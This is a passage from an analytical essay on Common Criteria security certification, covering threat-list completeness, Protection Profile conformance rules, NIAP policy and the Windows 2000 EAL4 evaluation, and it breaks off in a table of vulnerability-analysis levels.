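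The practical argument for leaving derivation out is that governments accept one another's certificates, so laboratories in different countries need to reach similar verdicts on similar documents. Two evaluators can agree more easily that a threat has no asset than that a list of eight threats should have had nine. Graydon and Kelly suspect that the standard leaves out subjective judgements about clarity for this reason. They reply that "imperfect evidence is more convincing than no evidence". Their reply is harder to apply to completeness, because an evaluator who finds no missing threat may not have thought of it. But an evaluator who does find one knows the list is incomplete, and the current rules don't require evaluators to look.

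### Other ways to catch a missing threat

Completeness could still be tested elsewhere in the system, most promisingly when a Protection Profile is drafted. Members of the network device community together know many attacks on routers, and they can ask one another what is missing before they publish. Most of the completeness in a good profile probably comes from this stage.

However, none of it comes from the evaluation of the profile. The evaluator applies the APE work units to the finished text and does not have to read the group's minutes or the threats it rejected. When a laboratory later evaluates a product against the certified profile, it can skip analyses that the profile's evaluators have already done and, under Common Criteria's manual, must assume that they did them correctly. This avoids duplicate work, but nobody may look at the threat list again until the next revision of the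 profile.

A profile does give the evaluator something outside the Security Target to compare it with. Under ASE_CCL.1-17, the evaluator checks the Security Target's threats against the profile's, and how much the vendor may change depends on the kind of conformance the profile demands:

- **Exact conformance.** The threats must be identical, with none missing and none added.
- **Strict conformance.** The vendor must keep all the profile's threats and may add more.
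- **Demonstrable conformance.** The vendor may describe the problem differently but must show that it is equivalent or more restrictive. One way is to show that any event that realises one of the profile's threats would also realise a threat, or violate a policy, in the Security Target.

Here evaluators look for missing threats, and a vendor cannot simply leave one out or use an assumption to rule it out. The CEM's example is a firewall vendor who assumes that the firewall is connected only to trusted devices, which would leave it with no untrusted traffic to filter.

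But the comparison can only show what is missing relative to the profile, and exact conformance prevents a vendor from correcting an omission in the profile itself. If our router company notices a threat that the network device profile lacks, it cannot add the threat to its Security Target and still claim exact conformance. It has to get the threat added to the profile. That may be the right arrangement for comparing products, since every router is then evaluated against the same list of threats, but it makes the list harder for vendors to improve.

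A vendor may also need to combine a profile for a firewall with an add-on module for a virtual private network. The evaluator of the combination checks that the threats, objectives and SFRs of its parts do not contradict one another. This check would not reveal a threat that arises only because the two functions share a device, for instance if an attacker who breaks into one can use it to reach the other. Neither document would necessarily contain such a threat.

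Evaluators use some outside knowledge when they consider what buyers expect. Under ASE_INT.1-7, they decide whether the description of the product's type is misleading. If people would expect a product of that type to have a certain function or work in a certain environment, and it does not, the overview has to discuss this adequately. So if a company calls its product a firewall and it cannot filter traffic, the evaluator should object. This is probably the closest that the evaluation of a Security Target comes to checking what the author left out. But the company only has to state the limitation clearly in the overview, and does not have to add the function or a threat that would call for it. The work unit also concerns functions and environments rather than threats, and buyers' expectations may be a poor guide to attacks that few of them have heard of.

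Certification bodies could go further, because the standard leaves them free to run their own schemes. A certifier who reads a router's Security Target and finds nothing about updates can ask why. Some schemes take an interest in how authors state the problem, as the Dutch and Spanish ones did when they commented on Dorofeev's approach. But this freedom doesn't oblige certifiers to look for gaps. Without a common rule, one country's certifier may insist on an extra threat while another accepts the same document as it stands.

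The rule that assurance must fit the stated attacker is more limited. The evaluator should object if the author's security assurance requirements (SARs) obviously do not match the attackers in the document. Otherwise, Common Criteria's evaluation manual (the CEM) states, "any explanation is correct, as long as it is coherent". The author can fix a mismatch by strengthening the vulnerability analysis or by describing a weaker attacker. The network device profile does not specify the attackers' skill, so its threat list gives the evaluator little to compare with the SARs. The wording is more demanding for a Security Target in the short Direct Rationale form, where the evaluator has to determine that the author has explained and justified each SAR, but the CEM does not explain what counts as justified.

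Finally, the laboratory searches the product for vulnerabilities. In the version 3.1 text that Graydon and Kelly quote, evaluators at the second and third assurance levels study the manuals, the functional specification, the design and the security architecture for potential weaknesses, and then try to exploit them. They may well find an attack method that the author never considered. If the listed threat is that an outsider gains an administrator's powers, it covers an evaluator getting in through a forgotten maintenance port, even if the author was thinking of stolen passwords.

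The vulnerability search helps less when the Security Target omits a whole kind of harm. Suppose the evaluator discovers that an outsider can read traffic passing through the router, and the Security Target has no threat or SFR about that traffic. The weakness may not violate any of the router's SFRs, in which case the evaluator would have little basis for a fail. The laboratory could still warn the company, which might fix the problem voluntarily. The search can therefore compensate for an author who overlooked some methods of attack, but much less for one who overlooked something that needs protecting.

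### The standard recast as an argument

Graydon and Kelly, two researchers in software assurance, asked whether a product's conformance to the standard would justify the conclusion buyers want to draw. They had seen committees and interested parties review similar standards only informally, and they wanted a more systematic method.

Their method has three steps. First, an analyst writes down the conclusion that users want and arranges the standard's requirements under it in a diagram, as claims and evidence. The diagram is in Goal Structuring Notation, which engineers use to argue that a system is safe. They chose the conclusion that the product "correctly implements countermeasures sufficient to minimise risk to assets". The analyst keeps the standard's wording where possible and leaves its gaps in place, so that any flaws in the standard also appear in the argument.

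Next, the analyst criticises the argument piece by piece, looking for vague terms, hidden assumptions, known fallacies and good practices that the standard does not require. The analyst treats every useful kind of evidence as obligatory unless its cost would be grossly disproportionate to the remaining risk and the confidence gained. Finally, the analyst goes back to the standard and discards any problem that came only from a mistake in drawing the diagram.

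One researcher carried this out on version 3.1 over several weeks. He found 173 issues and discarded 52 of them, about 30 percent, which left 121. They fall into these groups:

| Kind of issue | Number |
|---|---|
| Missing or inadequate evidence | 60 |
| Misleading or inadequate explanation of what evidence is for | 28 |
| Other, mainly vague language | 33 |

Many of the issues concern the examination of the product. For example, at the highest level the standard required developers to supply formal proofs but did not require evidence that the proofs were sound. It made "exhaustive" testing an objective at the top levels, although according to its notes the required tests are not strictly exhaustive. It also required "focused" or "methodical" vulnerability analysis without defining either word.

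Graydon and Kelly object that the standard set a clear security problem definition as an objective but only required evaluators to confirm that certain elements were present. The CEM partly meets this objection, since it requires evaluators to judge whether policies and assumptions are clear enough to use. For threats, it requires only that the agent, the asset and the adverse action be stated.

The other objection is that authors must explain their choice of SARs but need not do so convincingly. Graydon and Kelly reject the defence that buyers should judge this for themselves. They argue that if the standard requires evaluators to look at the explanation, readers will wrongly believe that somebody has judged the SARs appropriate for the intended use. The same worry applies to threats, because a buyer who learns that a laboratory evaluated the security problem definition may reasonably but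 wrongly suppose that somebody looked for missing threats.

The total of 121 issues calls for some caution because a single analyst made the judgements. He had a background in high-integrity systems but no particular expertise in security, which the paper argues should have made him less likely to find interesting issues. His background may also have led him to expect practices from aviation software that suit other products less well. Without a second analyst, nobody can tell how closely another person's list would have matched his. The total also gives a vague word the same weight as a missing proof.

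The study also tests the standard against a stronger conclusion than the standard's authors allow. Their conclusion covers only the security problem as the evaluated document's author defined it. Graydon and Kelly chose the stronger conclusion because they wanted to evaluate the standard as people use it. But they left out the CEM, the evaluation of Protection Profiles and the rules for products composed of separately evaluated parts. They acknowledge that experienced evaluators might apply the standard correctly despite its flaws. None of the fifteen issues they describe in detail, which they consider among the most serious, is about an incomplete threat list. The study is good evidence that a much-reviewed standard can contain many gaps, but the CEM's own text is better evidence on completeness.

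Graydon and Kelly also suggest a remedy that does not depend on a new edition of the standard. Authors can demand the missing evidence by writing extended requirements, which are requirements not found in the catalogue. An extended requirement for threats would need careful wording, because under ASE_ECD.1-12 an extended assurance requirement has to be measurable and avoid the need for subjective judgement by the evaluator. "The evaluator shall confirm that the threat list is complete" would probably not qualify.

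A more modest requirement might let evaluators judge completeness against a public catalogue of attacks. A profile for routers could name such a catalogue and require whoever writes the threat list to include a threat for each attack or give a reason for leaving it out. The profile would also have to supply the work units for checking this. An evaluator could then find an omission by comparing two documents, without having to think of the attack first. The list would be complete only with respect to the catalogue, but the people who compile the catalogue would have no reason to leave out attacks that one vendor's router cannot withstand.

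## Who writes the threats: vendors, governments and technical communities

Because evaluators do not have to look for missing threats, the content of a threat list depends mostly on its author. A vendor writing its own Security Target, a government agency and an international technical community face different pressures, and different people can object to what each one writes.

| | Vendor's own Security Target | Government profile | Collaborative profile |
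|---|---|---|---|
| Who is in the room | The vendor, often with a consultant | Agency staff | Vendors, agencies, laboratories and academics |
| Who can object | The evaluators and the certifier | Laboratories and vendors, but the agency decides | Members, the public, and the schemes |
| What the public sees | The Security Target and a certification report | The profile and a short record of changes | Drafts, the profile, its test activities and governments' endorsements |

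### The vendor and its consultant

If our router company writes a Security Target without a profile, it may well hire a consultant. In *Impacts of Third Party Consultants on Common Criteria Assurances*, Arnold (2006), technical director of an American evaluation laboratory, reported that companies frequently used consultants for anything from simple tasks to "turn-key" evaluations. He lists Security Targets and even Protection Profiles among the things consultants produced, along with design documents, test evidence and manuals.

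Arnold's consultants give the company templates, examples or questionnaires. They also interview staff, read existing documents and reverse-engineer the product. As a last resort, they start from a hypothesis. His slides cover evidence in general, not threats specifically, but the choice of method probably affects the threat list. A template is likely to reproduce threats that earlier evaluators accepted, whereas an interview might bring out an attack that worries the engineers.

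Arnold thinks consultants usually help, because they reduce the number of problems evaluators find and answer questions faster. He also warns that consultants can make errors when they work from second-hand material, and that an organisation has a conflict of interest when it both advises and evaluates. He gives no figures, and as a laboratory director he had reason to favour well-prepared documents.

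Patel is more critical, describing consultants who aim for the smallest claim that a laboratory can evaluate, and vendors who copy an old Security Target along with its outdated claims. He draws on earlier critics and on his own work at one laboratory from 2019 to 2021, and does not estimate how common either practice is. But vendors have a clear incentive to keep the list of threats short. Each extra threat may need more SFRs, evidence and tests, and the vendor, who also pays the laboratory, does not get a better certificate for a longer list.

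The certifier can object to what the vendor writes. Patel found a published Security Target whose revision history records that the vendor expanded the TOE boundary to address the certifier's observations. Buyers normally see the document only after the evaluation is over, so they have no comparable chance to comment.

### A government writing for its own purchases

A government agency writes as a buyer and has to use the product, so it has less reason than a vendor to leave out awkward threats. NIAP (2004) describes how American officials grouped products into technology areas and planned a family of profiles for each. Profiles that assumed stronger threats required more "robustness", meaning stronger security functions and deeper assurance. A product that met a higher profile also met the lower ones in its family. Buyers could therefore choose between several strengths of attacker without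 letting vendors choose the threats.

An agency can also ask for more than vendors and laboratories can manage. One agency wrote a high-robustness profile for separation kernels, small operating-system cores that keep programs apart. NIAP acknowledged in a later notice that evaluations against the profile had revealed a number of difficulties.

Outsiders can comment on such profiles but have no vote. Agencies do sometimes act on the comments. In December 2008, laboratory comments led the Information Assurance Directorate to change the cryptography requirements in its *U.S. Government Virtual Private Network (VPN) Boundary Gateway Protection Profile* (2008). The release record lists no other changes since the initial release in February 2006. It does not include the comments or their date, so it does not show how long the directorate took to respond.

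### A community of vendors, laboratories and schemes

Vendors selling in several countries wanted a common list. Intel (2011) proposed that technical communities develop new profiles, partly to strengthen mutual recognition. The CCRA Management Committee adopted a similar plan in Paris in September 2012. According to its *CCRA Vision Statement*, vendors, laboratories and other interested parties would be able to influence the new collaborative profiles, which should also be tools for fair competition. All the member nations agreed on the concept, but two objected to limiting recognition of other evaluations to EAL 2.

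Progress was slow at first. Eleven months later, the Common Criteria website listed 119 profiles, none of them collaborative (atsec, 2013).

The network device community, ND iTC, then published a draft of the profile's supporting document, which contains the evaluators' test activities, in September 2014. It revised the draft after public comments, sent it to the schemes' development board and revised it again before releasing version 1.0 in February 2015. Outsiders therefore had two opportunities to object before the release.

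The acknowledgements in ND iTC's 2023 profile do not list private customers such as banks and hospitals separately, although some might count as industry. Rival vendors can point out one another's omissions, but they also share an interest in avoiding requirements that none of their products meets. ND iTC describes the profile as a minimal set of requirements expected of all network devices, so a threat that only a few expensive products can resist would be hard to include.

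Governments can decide whether to endorse the finished profile. The Canadian Common Criteria Program (2026) endorsed version 4.0 six weeks after its release and called the security problem definition appropriate for the intended uses. That is a judgement about the content of the threat list, which the profile's evaluators never have to make. "Appropriate" is a weaker claim than "complete", however, and the programme does not explain which other threats it considered.

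### How far a Security Target may depart from its profile

The profile's author chooses which of the three conformance types applies. For strict and demonstrable conformance, Common Criteria sets a general rule, which can be written as:

- Products(ST) ⊆ Products(PP): every product that meets the Security Target also meets the profile.
- Environments(PP) ⊆ Environments(ST): every environment that meets the profile also meets the Security Target.

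The vendor may therefore add requirements for its router, but not for the customer's premises. The network device profile requires exact conformance, but its entries can illustrate what a vendor could do under each type of conformance.

**Demonstrable conformance** would let the company replace the threat of a doctored update with the broader threat that an attacker gets unauthorised software onto the router by any means. Arnold and Compton (2013) note in *Exact Conformance* that this freedom suits product types that already have several similar profiles, because a vendor can write one Security Target and claim conformance to all of them.

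**Strict conformance** lets the company drop an assumption only if it replaces the customer's corresponding duty with an objective for the router itself. For example, if the router has a tamper-resistant case, the company could make physical protection the router's objective instead of the customer's duty, and drop the assumption that nobody will attack the router physically. The evaluators would then have to examine the case.

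Exact conformance rules out both changes. The physical assumption stays, and the company gets no credit for the better case. The company can add a threat only if the profile's author has already written it for an optional SFR. For instance, if a profile had an optional requirement for tamper detection with its own threat of physical attack, the company could include both.

Whoever writes an exact profile also controls what vendors may combine with it. In its *Allowed-with list*, ND iTC permits certain add-on modules, including a firewall module dated March 2026, but no claims to other profiles. No one can build a new profile on top of an exact one either. Under the looser types, a passport-card profile can build on existing profiles for the chip and the card's operating system.

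### Why NIAP gave up assurance levels

Within about three years, US policy on products without a profile went from requiring at least EAL 4 to allowing at most EAL 2. From October 2007, NIAP accepted products that met a US government profile or sought EAL 4 or above (NIAP, 2008), so a vendor could still write its own threats if it paid for a fairly deep examination. *New NIAP Strategy on the Horizon* (Carothers, June 2009) reported that the scheme would eliminate its medium-robustness profile. By early 2010, a product had to meet a US profile or, if none existed, could be considered only at EAL 2, according to *Changes in store for Common Criteria* (Route Fifty, 2010). By September 2013 the EAL 2 route had also closed, and Arnold and Compton told a conference that vendors could no longer add claims for features that the profile did not cover.

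According to a reader's comment under atsec's *To PP or not to PP* (2012), NIAP's director, Mark Loepker, explained the reasoning at a conference in September 2012. He argued that a vendor could get a high EAL for a product even if its Security Target left out important requirements. A profile with assurance activities tailored to the product type, he said, would cover all the relevant requirements, so the product would be more secure despite a lower base EAL.

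The commenter replied that Loepker had treated two separate questions as one: whether to use a common profile and whether to use levels. This is a good objection, because a scheme can fix the threats for all routers and still let buyers choose how deeply laboratories examine the routers. NIAP's own robustness families had worked roughly like that. The commenter suggested keeping the levels but adapting each to the product type.

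The better argument for dropping the higher levels is repeatability. According to the vision statement, as quoted by atsec, collaborative profiles would stop at EAL 2 unless a community could show that different schemes could repeat the evaluation activities. Deeper analysis depends more on the individual evaluator, so it is harder for one country to rely on another's verdict.

NIAP applied exact conformance before the standard defined it. In 2013, Arnold and Compton asked for an addendum with proper rules for it. The first draft, Common Criteria's *CC and CEM addenda* (2017), was released for trial use. NIAP was the technical editor of the revised version, Common Criteria's *CC and CEM addenda* (2021). CC:2022 then added exact conformance to the standard, so one country's purchasing rule became an option for every scheme.

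Buyers gained public test activities as well as products they can compare. In one test Patel describes, the evaluator offers a device one encryption algorithm at a time and compares what the device accepts with what the Security Target claims. A buyer can read how the laboratory was supposed to run the test, and a vendor can run it before submitting the product. NIAP (2023) also lists predictability, speed and lower cost as benefits, but it is a brochure for vendors and gives no figures.

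Vendors and some buyers could no longer choose how deep an evaluation went. Ken Hake, who managed atsec's American laboratory, wrote in 2012 that his clients' customers kept asking for higher levels. He also doubted that agencies within one government, let alone several governments, could share the same requirements, because their environments carry different risks. A later atsec post, *Vendor Viewpoints (from a Lab)*, mentions a vendor that was getting two certificates from an evaluation in one place, because the American scheme demanded exact conformance to the profile and another scheme let the vendor exceed it. The vendor considered this workable with some extra effort, so exact conformance need not prevent deeper claims under another scheme. But buyers can't learn about the additional protection from the American certificate.

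A common profile can also fail to cover a product's main purpose. According to atsec's *Understanding Policy Letter 12 core functionality*, NIAP updated its acceptance policy in February 2025 to require that the profile cover the product's core functionality, defined as the main purpose for which the vendor markets it. Without this rule, a vendor could have a storage appliance evaluated as a network device, and the evaluation would test its login and updates but not how it protects stored files.

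A common threat list was probably worthwhile for routers, because many vendors sell similar products and the list stops them from leaving out an awkward threat. It is less worthwhile for an unusual product, whose vendor may understand its threats better than the people who wrote the protection profile.

### Whether new attacks lead to new threats

The network device profile shows how long a vendor may have to wait for a new threat to be added. These are the release dates of its supporting document, and the profile itself sometimes followed a little later.

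| Version | Released | Full months since the previous version |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | February 2015 | – |
| 2.0 | May 2017 | 26 |
| 2.1 | August 2018 | 15 |
| 2.2 | December 2019 | 16 |
| 3.0 | April 2023 | 39 |
| 4.0 | November 2025 | 31 |

The community's next main version came more than three years after version 2.2. If somebody had discovered a new kind of attack just after version 2.2, exact conformance would have stopped vendors from adding the threat themselves until the community added it. That could have come sooner than the next main version, because the community also issued smaller updates, such as ND iTC's version 2.2e in March 2020.

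The release history mentions public drafts, reviews and comments received, but it does not connect any of these versions with an attack. Threats can disappear between profiles, as the leftover-data threat in NSA's 2012 profile did, but no public record links a new threat in this profile to a particular attack.

NIAP can correct or interpret a profile between versions by issuing technical decisions. According to the revision history in its *Protection Profile for Application Software* (2025), NIAP released version 1.0 in October 2014 and added encryption options 16 days later, so it can change a profile quickly. In 2016 it added requirements for servers that use TLS, the protocol behind secure web connections, and clarified several points in response to queries. The 2019 and 2021 versions incorporated accumulated technical decisions. No attack or new threat appears in the entries up to 2021.

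A revision history is only a summary, so an attack may have prompted one of the technical decisions without being listed. The network device profile's threats are also broad enough to cover many new attacks. If researchers break an encryption protocol, for example, the useful response is to remove it from the permitted options or add a test. For attacks like this, how quickly the SFRs and tests change matters more than how old the threat list is.

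A new kind of harm needs a new entry, but readers currently can't measure how long it takes to add one. The writers could easily fix this by recording, next to each threat they add or delete, the date somebody raised it and the reason for the change.

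## How assumptions and the evaluated configuration narrow the claim

A certificate can be accurate and still give a buyer very little information. A Security Target may assume that nobody hostile will use the product, leave an important function to another product, or specify a configuration in which features that would be hard to evaluate are switched off. The Common Criteria permits all of this, and there are often good reasons for it. A much-discussed case is the certificate Microsoft received for Windows 2000 in October 2002.

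### Windows 2000 and its friendly users

The laboratory of Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC) evaluated Windows 2000 against the National Security Agency's *Controlled Access Protection Profile* (1999). The profile is for operating systems that several people share, and the agency based it on class C2 of the Orange Book. To meet it, a system must identify its users, let them control who can open their files, and log what they do.

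The agency describes the profile's users as "non-hostile and well-managed" and the danger as inadvertent or casual attempts to breach security. It does not intend the profile for places that face determined, well-funded attackers, and warns that the profile does not fully address malicious developers or administrators.

The profile lists no threats at all, because the agency derived every objective from three policies. It has seven assumptions, and these four exclude the most:

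- **A.COOP.** Authorised users cooperate, in a benign environment.
- **A.NO_EVIL_ADM.** Administrators are not careless, negligent or hostile, and they follow the manual.
- **A.PEER.** Every other system that the product communicates with is under the same management and follows the same security policy.
- **A.CONNECT.** All connections to peripheral devices are inside controlled premises, and somebody has protected the internal communication paths.

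Taken literally, A.PEER rules out the internet. An employee who opens a public website is communicating with a computer under somebody else's management.

Microsoft's *Windows 2000 Security Target* (2002) goes beyond what the profile required. It keeps all seven assumptions but adds three policies and nine threats, and it raises the assurance level from EAL 3 to EAL 4. According to its title page, SAIC also prepared this document, which is the kind of double role that Arnold warned about. The added threats read like a list of features restated as failures, and none mentions a worm or a malicious e-mail attachment. Seven of the nine include the phrase "failure of the system". One, for example, is that unauthorised actions go undetected because the system fails to record them.

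| Inside the evaluation | Outside the evaluation |
|---|---|
| Three editions of Windows 2000, each with Service Pack 3 and one hotfix | Other versions and patch levels |
| Eight named Compaq and Dell models | Cables and network equipment between the computers |
| Active Directory (the database of user accounts), the Kerberos login protocol, IPsec and file encryption | E-mail, certificate authority services, web-based applications and firewall functions |

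SAIC ran Microsoft's entire automated test suite on five configurations, from a lone workstation to a server that manages a network, and added its own tests. The evaluated system was therefore far from stripped down. The validators who reviewed the work also trusted users less than the profile did. The National Information Assurance Partnership's *Validation Report Microsoft Corporation Windows 2000* (2002) calls the environment "relatively benign" but expects that users may try to bypass the controls, which is hard to reconcile with A.COOP.

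The same report includes a case where a wider TOE boundary removed a requirement. The profile required the system to test the hardware beneath it. Microsoft and SAIC argued that the requirement applied only to hardware outside the TOE, and they had put the hardware inside the TOE. The scheme agreed after considerable discussion.

### Shapiro's critique

Jonathan Shapiro, who was developing a secure operating system at Johns Hopkins University, attacked the certificate in the widely shared *Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*. He translates the profile's description of its users into advice that begins "Don't hook this to the Internet, don't run e-mail". He also explains why an assurance level means nothing without the requirements behind it. In his example, a customer needs software that paints the screen black, but Shapiro could write software that very reliably paints it red and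 have it evaluated at EAL 4.

His advice about the internet follows from A.PEER, and his advice about e-mail fits the list of exclusions. His warning against installing software from anyone you don't completely trust is less well supported, because the profile's caveat seems to be about malicious developers of the operating system, and he extends it to word processors.

A system that meets weak requirements may or may not meet stronger ones, and SAIC had no reason to find out, so the certificate does not confirm Shapiro's claim that Windows security is hopelessly inadequate. He also wrote, incorrectly, that an EAL 4 evaluation does not have to examine the software at all. Jarvis (2004) replied in a blog post, *On Shapiro's Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*, that quotes the evaluation manual of the time. Evaluators had to study a sample of the code, whose size they could choose, and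 carry out their own vulnerability analysis against attackers with low attack potential.

But Jarvis accepts the main point, that the profile is not enough to protect a computer on the internet, and answers that nobody had claimed it was. That answer is only partly true, because the National Security Agency also wrote that conforming products are suitable for commercial and government use in an environment with a "moderate" level of risk. A reader could easily take that to include an ordinary office with an internet connection. Shapiro (2002), in the mailing-list discussion *Windows 2000 declared secure*, called the word "moderate" "very unfortunate" and attributed it to a kind of grade inflation among people who feared that assurance would look impossibly difficult. That is one critic's guess at other people's motives, but the word does fit poorly with the assumption that all users cooperate.

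Shapiro also concedes that Microsoft used the most complete operating system profile then standardised, and that commercial Unix-based systems were no better in this respect. The American scheme archived the profile in December 2009, according to sec-certs' *Controlled Access Protection Profile, Version 1.d*. Similar assumptions remain in use. Today's network device profile, for example, assumes that administrators are trusted.

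### Functions left to another product

Our router could check administrators' passwords itself. But a customer may prefer to keep all its accounts in one directory server, so the company could have the router send each login to that server and act on the response. Patel points out that authentication is then assumed rather than evaluated. In his view, each such delegation may be reasonable, but enough of them leave little evaluated.

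The laboratory can still test that the router refuses a login when the directory rejects it, but not whether the directory blocks an account after five wrong guesses or whether a former employee's account still works. The threat of password guessing may well remain in the Security Target, now mapped to an objective for the environment, so a buyer who reads only the list of threats would notice no difference.

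The directory can have its own certificate, but two certificates don't always cover the connection between the products. Suppose that in 2003 the department had connected the router to a Windows 2000 server that kept its accounts in Active Directory. SAIC had evaluated Active Directory, but within a network of only Windows 2000 machines. Microsoft states in the Security Target, following the profile, that there are no requirements about trusting external systems or the links to them. The router company would assume that the directory works. Unless the company had also included an SFR for the connection, neither laboratory would have tested whether an attacker could change the directory's response on its way to the router.

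### JeffOS and the features left out

In the Microsoft security blog post *The Importance of the “Evaluated Configuration” in Common Criteria Evaluations*, a former evaluator who signs himself Jeff imagines selling an operating system called JeffOS to governments. He needs a certificate and wants it as cheaply as possible. The cost of producing evidence probably grows with the number of components, and an evaluator might demand an expensive design change in any of them. So he submits only the kernel and the bare minimum of drivers and utilities, without graphics or complicated network protocols, and still gets a certificate he can advertise.

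JeffOS is fictional, but the attitude it illustrates was apparently real. According to the post, every vendor in the author's early days as an evaluator asked at some point for the minimum changes needed to pass. This is one person's recollection, without figures, published by a company that sells operating systems. The reasoning is still convincing. If no rival has had its DNS server evaluated (DNS is the system that turns names into network addresses), a customer who needs an evaluated one gains nothing by switching, so no vendor has to do better.

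The former evaluator wants vendors to compete on how much their evaluations cover. He compares a JeffOS whose evaluation includes a web server and a database with a rival whose evaluation covers only the kernel, a command shell and basic networking. He says someone who wants to run a website should prefer the first, and he urges customers to tell vendors so. Microsoft's *Windows Vista and Windows Server 2008 are Common Criteria Certified at EAL4+* later promoted an evaluation that supported "a rich set of real world features". This is the vendor's own description, but it suggests that vendors do not always narrow the evaluated configuration.

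An evaluated feature can also be switched off in use. Microsoft's *Chapter 3*, the security settings chapter of the Windows 2000 configuration guide, notes that the evaluated configuration must be able to record certain events but does not have to record them. A department could therefore turn off most of its logging and stay within the evaluated configuration. The threat of undetected actions would still count as countered, even if such actions went undetected.

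### One router, two boundaries

Suppose the router company writes its own Security Target without a profile and considers two versions for the same router. In the broad version, the TOE includes the router and its cloud dashboard, the router checks passwords itself, and administrators can log in over the network. In the narrow version, the company leaves the dashboard out of the TOE and relies on the customer's directory to check passwords. It also tells customers to switch off remote administration and assumes that everyone on the internal network is friendly.

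| Threat | Broad version | Narrow version |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider guesses an administrator's password | Tested | Assumed: the directory blocks the account |
| An intruder takes over the dashboard and changes the router's settings | Tested | Assumed: the dashboard is secure |
| An employee attacks the router from the internal network | Tested | Assumed: employees are friendly |
| An attacker hijacks an administrator's remote session | Tested | Unmentioned |
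| An attacker supplies a doctored update | Tested | Tested |
| A burglar opens the router's case | Assumed: the room is locked | Assumed: the room is locked |
| Someone reads the traffic passing through the router | Unmentioned | Unmentioned |

The laboratory tests the router's defences against five of the seven threats in the broad version but only one in the narrow version. Both versions can pass at the same EAL.

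For the buyer, a threat that is never mentioned is worse than one ruled out by a stated assumption. The department can read the assumption that employees are friendly, decide that it is false and look for another router. But nothing in the narrow threat list would remind it of remote sessions. The instruction to switch them off would be in the manual, and an administrator who wants to work from home may well ignore it.

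A broader claim is not necessarily more honest. If the dashboard runs on another company's cloud service, the router company may be unable to give evaluators the design documents or access they need. Patel describes evaluations that stall because the vendor has promised evidence for components it does not control.

Exact conformance would keep out the assumption about friendly employees, unless the profile's own authors had made it.

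### The defence that the exclusions are public

No laboratory can evaluate a product together with everything it might connect to, so every evaluation needs a boundary. Defenders of the scheme add that this boundary is disclosed. Jarvis tells buyers to read the functional requirements in the Security Target and check whether they cover what the buyers need. He argues that the framework is not to blame if people compare products by EAL alone.

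Microsoft published the exclusions in the Security Target and repeated them almost word for word in *Chapter 2. Security Administration*, part of the administrator's guide. *The New Common Criteria Security Evaluation Scheme and the Windows 2000 Evaluation*, also from Microsoft, lists three guides for customers, including one for ordinary users.

Outsiders could also find the limits quickly. Microsoft announced the certificate on 29 October 2002. Two days later, The Register's *How to get certified security for Win2k, by Microsoft* (2002) went through the assumptions and concluded that adding any other operating system to the network would end the certified security. However, an anonymous security professional had pointed The Register to the documents and called the certified setup "a far cry from most installations".

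It is harder to establish whether ordinary buyers read such documents. Patel's impression as an evaluator, which is not a measurement, is that they rarely check what a narrow boundary leaves out. In the 2002 mailing-list discussion, Shapiro and the security specialist Adam Shostack disagreed about much but agreed that businesses treated EAL 4 systems as good enough to deploy. In a comment on Rich's online article *Is Common Criteria Certification Worth Anything?* (2008), someone who had taken a product through certification as a vendor called it "simply a checkbox" for selling to the federal government. None of this is a survey, and people who comment on such articles are probably more critical than most. Still, it all suggests that buyers rarely examine what was evaluated, and even Jarvis admits that consumers who don't understand a profile won't understand a Security Target that claims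 to meet it.

Buyers also heard about the certificate from sources that were easier to read. Microsoft "heavily touted" it, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Windows and Common Criteria* (2003). In its press release, Microsoft (2002) called the certificate a milestone and credited SAIC with "rigorous and exhaustive testing at the source-code level". Under the manual Jarvis quotes, an EAL 4 evaluation only required the laboratory to examine a sample of the code.

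### Whether customers ran the certified system

There seems to be no published count of how many Windows 2000 computers ran in the evaluated configuration, but indirect evidence suggests that many did not. A newly installed computer was not in that configuration, because the customer first had to work through Microsoft's configuration guide. The guide's introduction separates settings that the Security Target requires from those that are good practice. Customers then had to make sure that routine maintenance did not undo the required settings.

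The standard installation also included more than most servers needed. Seltzer (2003), in *Microsoft Locks Barn Door 2003; Horse Still Inside*, reports that it came with Internet Information Server, Microsoft's web server, although insiders told him that large customers had suggested during testing that it be removed. Microsoft acknowledged in its installation advice that the web server's basic configuration contained many of the most widely exploited vulnerabilities, and recommended disabling it. Web-based applications were outside the evaluation, and a public web server would also have violated the A.PEER assumption. So some of the best-known attacks on Windows 2000 went through a part of the product that the certificate did not cover.

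The assumptions about people are no easier to meet. *System Evaluation and Assurance*, a textbook chapter, argues that government agencies wrongly assume their workforce is trainable and well disciplined. It adds that the access controls in common operating systems often go unused because running programs with administrator powers is much simpler. Access control was the main requirement of the Controlled Access profile. Even if SAIC tested it thoroughly, the department could lose its benefit immediately by running programs as administrator, without changing any certified setting.

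Reading the documents would not have solved this for most customers. If, as Shapiro believed, no more complete operating system profile existed, a department that read A.PEER in 2002 and needed the internet could not buy a better-certified alternative. It could refuse to buy, or it could add its own firewall and other protections and accept that the certificate did not cover the result. The defence that exclusions are public is strongest where buyers can choose between certified products with different boundaries, and where enough buyers care about the difference for vendors to notice.

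## How attacks are tested and scored

After the company sets the scope of the evaluation, the laboratory tries to break the product. The standard's label for this work is AVA_VAN, for vulnerability analysis, followed by a number from 1 to 5 that shows its depth. Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (CEM, 2022) requires evaluators to decide whether an attacker of a stated strength could break the product in its intended environment.

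### From search to verdict

For our router, the full procedure goes like this:

1. The evaluators confirm that the router on the bench matches the evaluated configuration and that the test network meets the relevant conditions for the environment.
2. They search public sources, such as security mailing lists and research papers, for known weaknesses. They add any they noticed during earlier parts of the evaluation.
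3. They read the company's design documents and guess at flaws that nobody has reported. The manual suggests five headings: bypassing a protection, tampering with it, attacking it directly (for example, by guessing passwords), monitoring the device for leaks, and misuse caused by poor instructions.
4. They cross off any weakness that the environment makes unusable. If only authorised staff can reach the router, they need not test a weakness to physical tampering.
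5. They write a test for each remaining weakness, in enough detail for another evaluator to repeat it, and run the tests. They can improvise more along the way.
6. They compare each successful attack with the claimed attacker. If that attacker could carry it out, the product fails. If the attack needs someone stronger, they record a residual vulnerability in the private technical report, and the product can still pass.

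Assumptions directly affect the testing because evaluators cross off attacks that the assumptions rule out. The narrow version of our router's Security Target assumed friendly employees, so an evaluator could drop attacks by employees before running any of them.

The levels differ in what the evaluators study, how systematically they search and how strong an attacker the product must resist.

| Level | What evaluators study | How they look for flaws | Attacker to resist |
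|---|---|---|---|
| AVA_VAN.1 | Public sources, the Security Target and the manuals | Search for known weaknesses | Basic |
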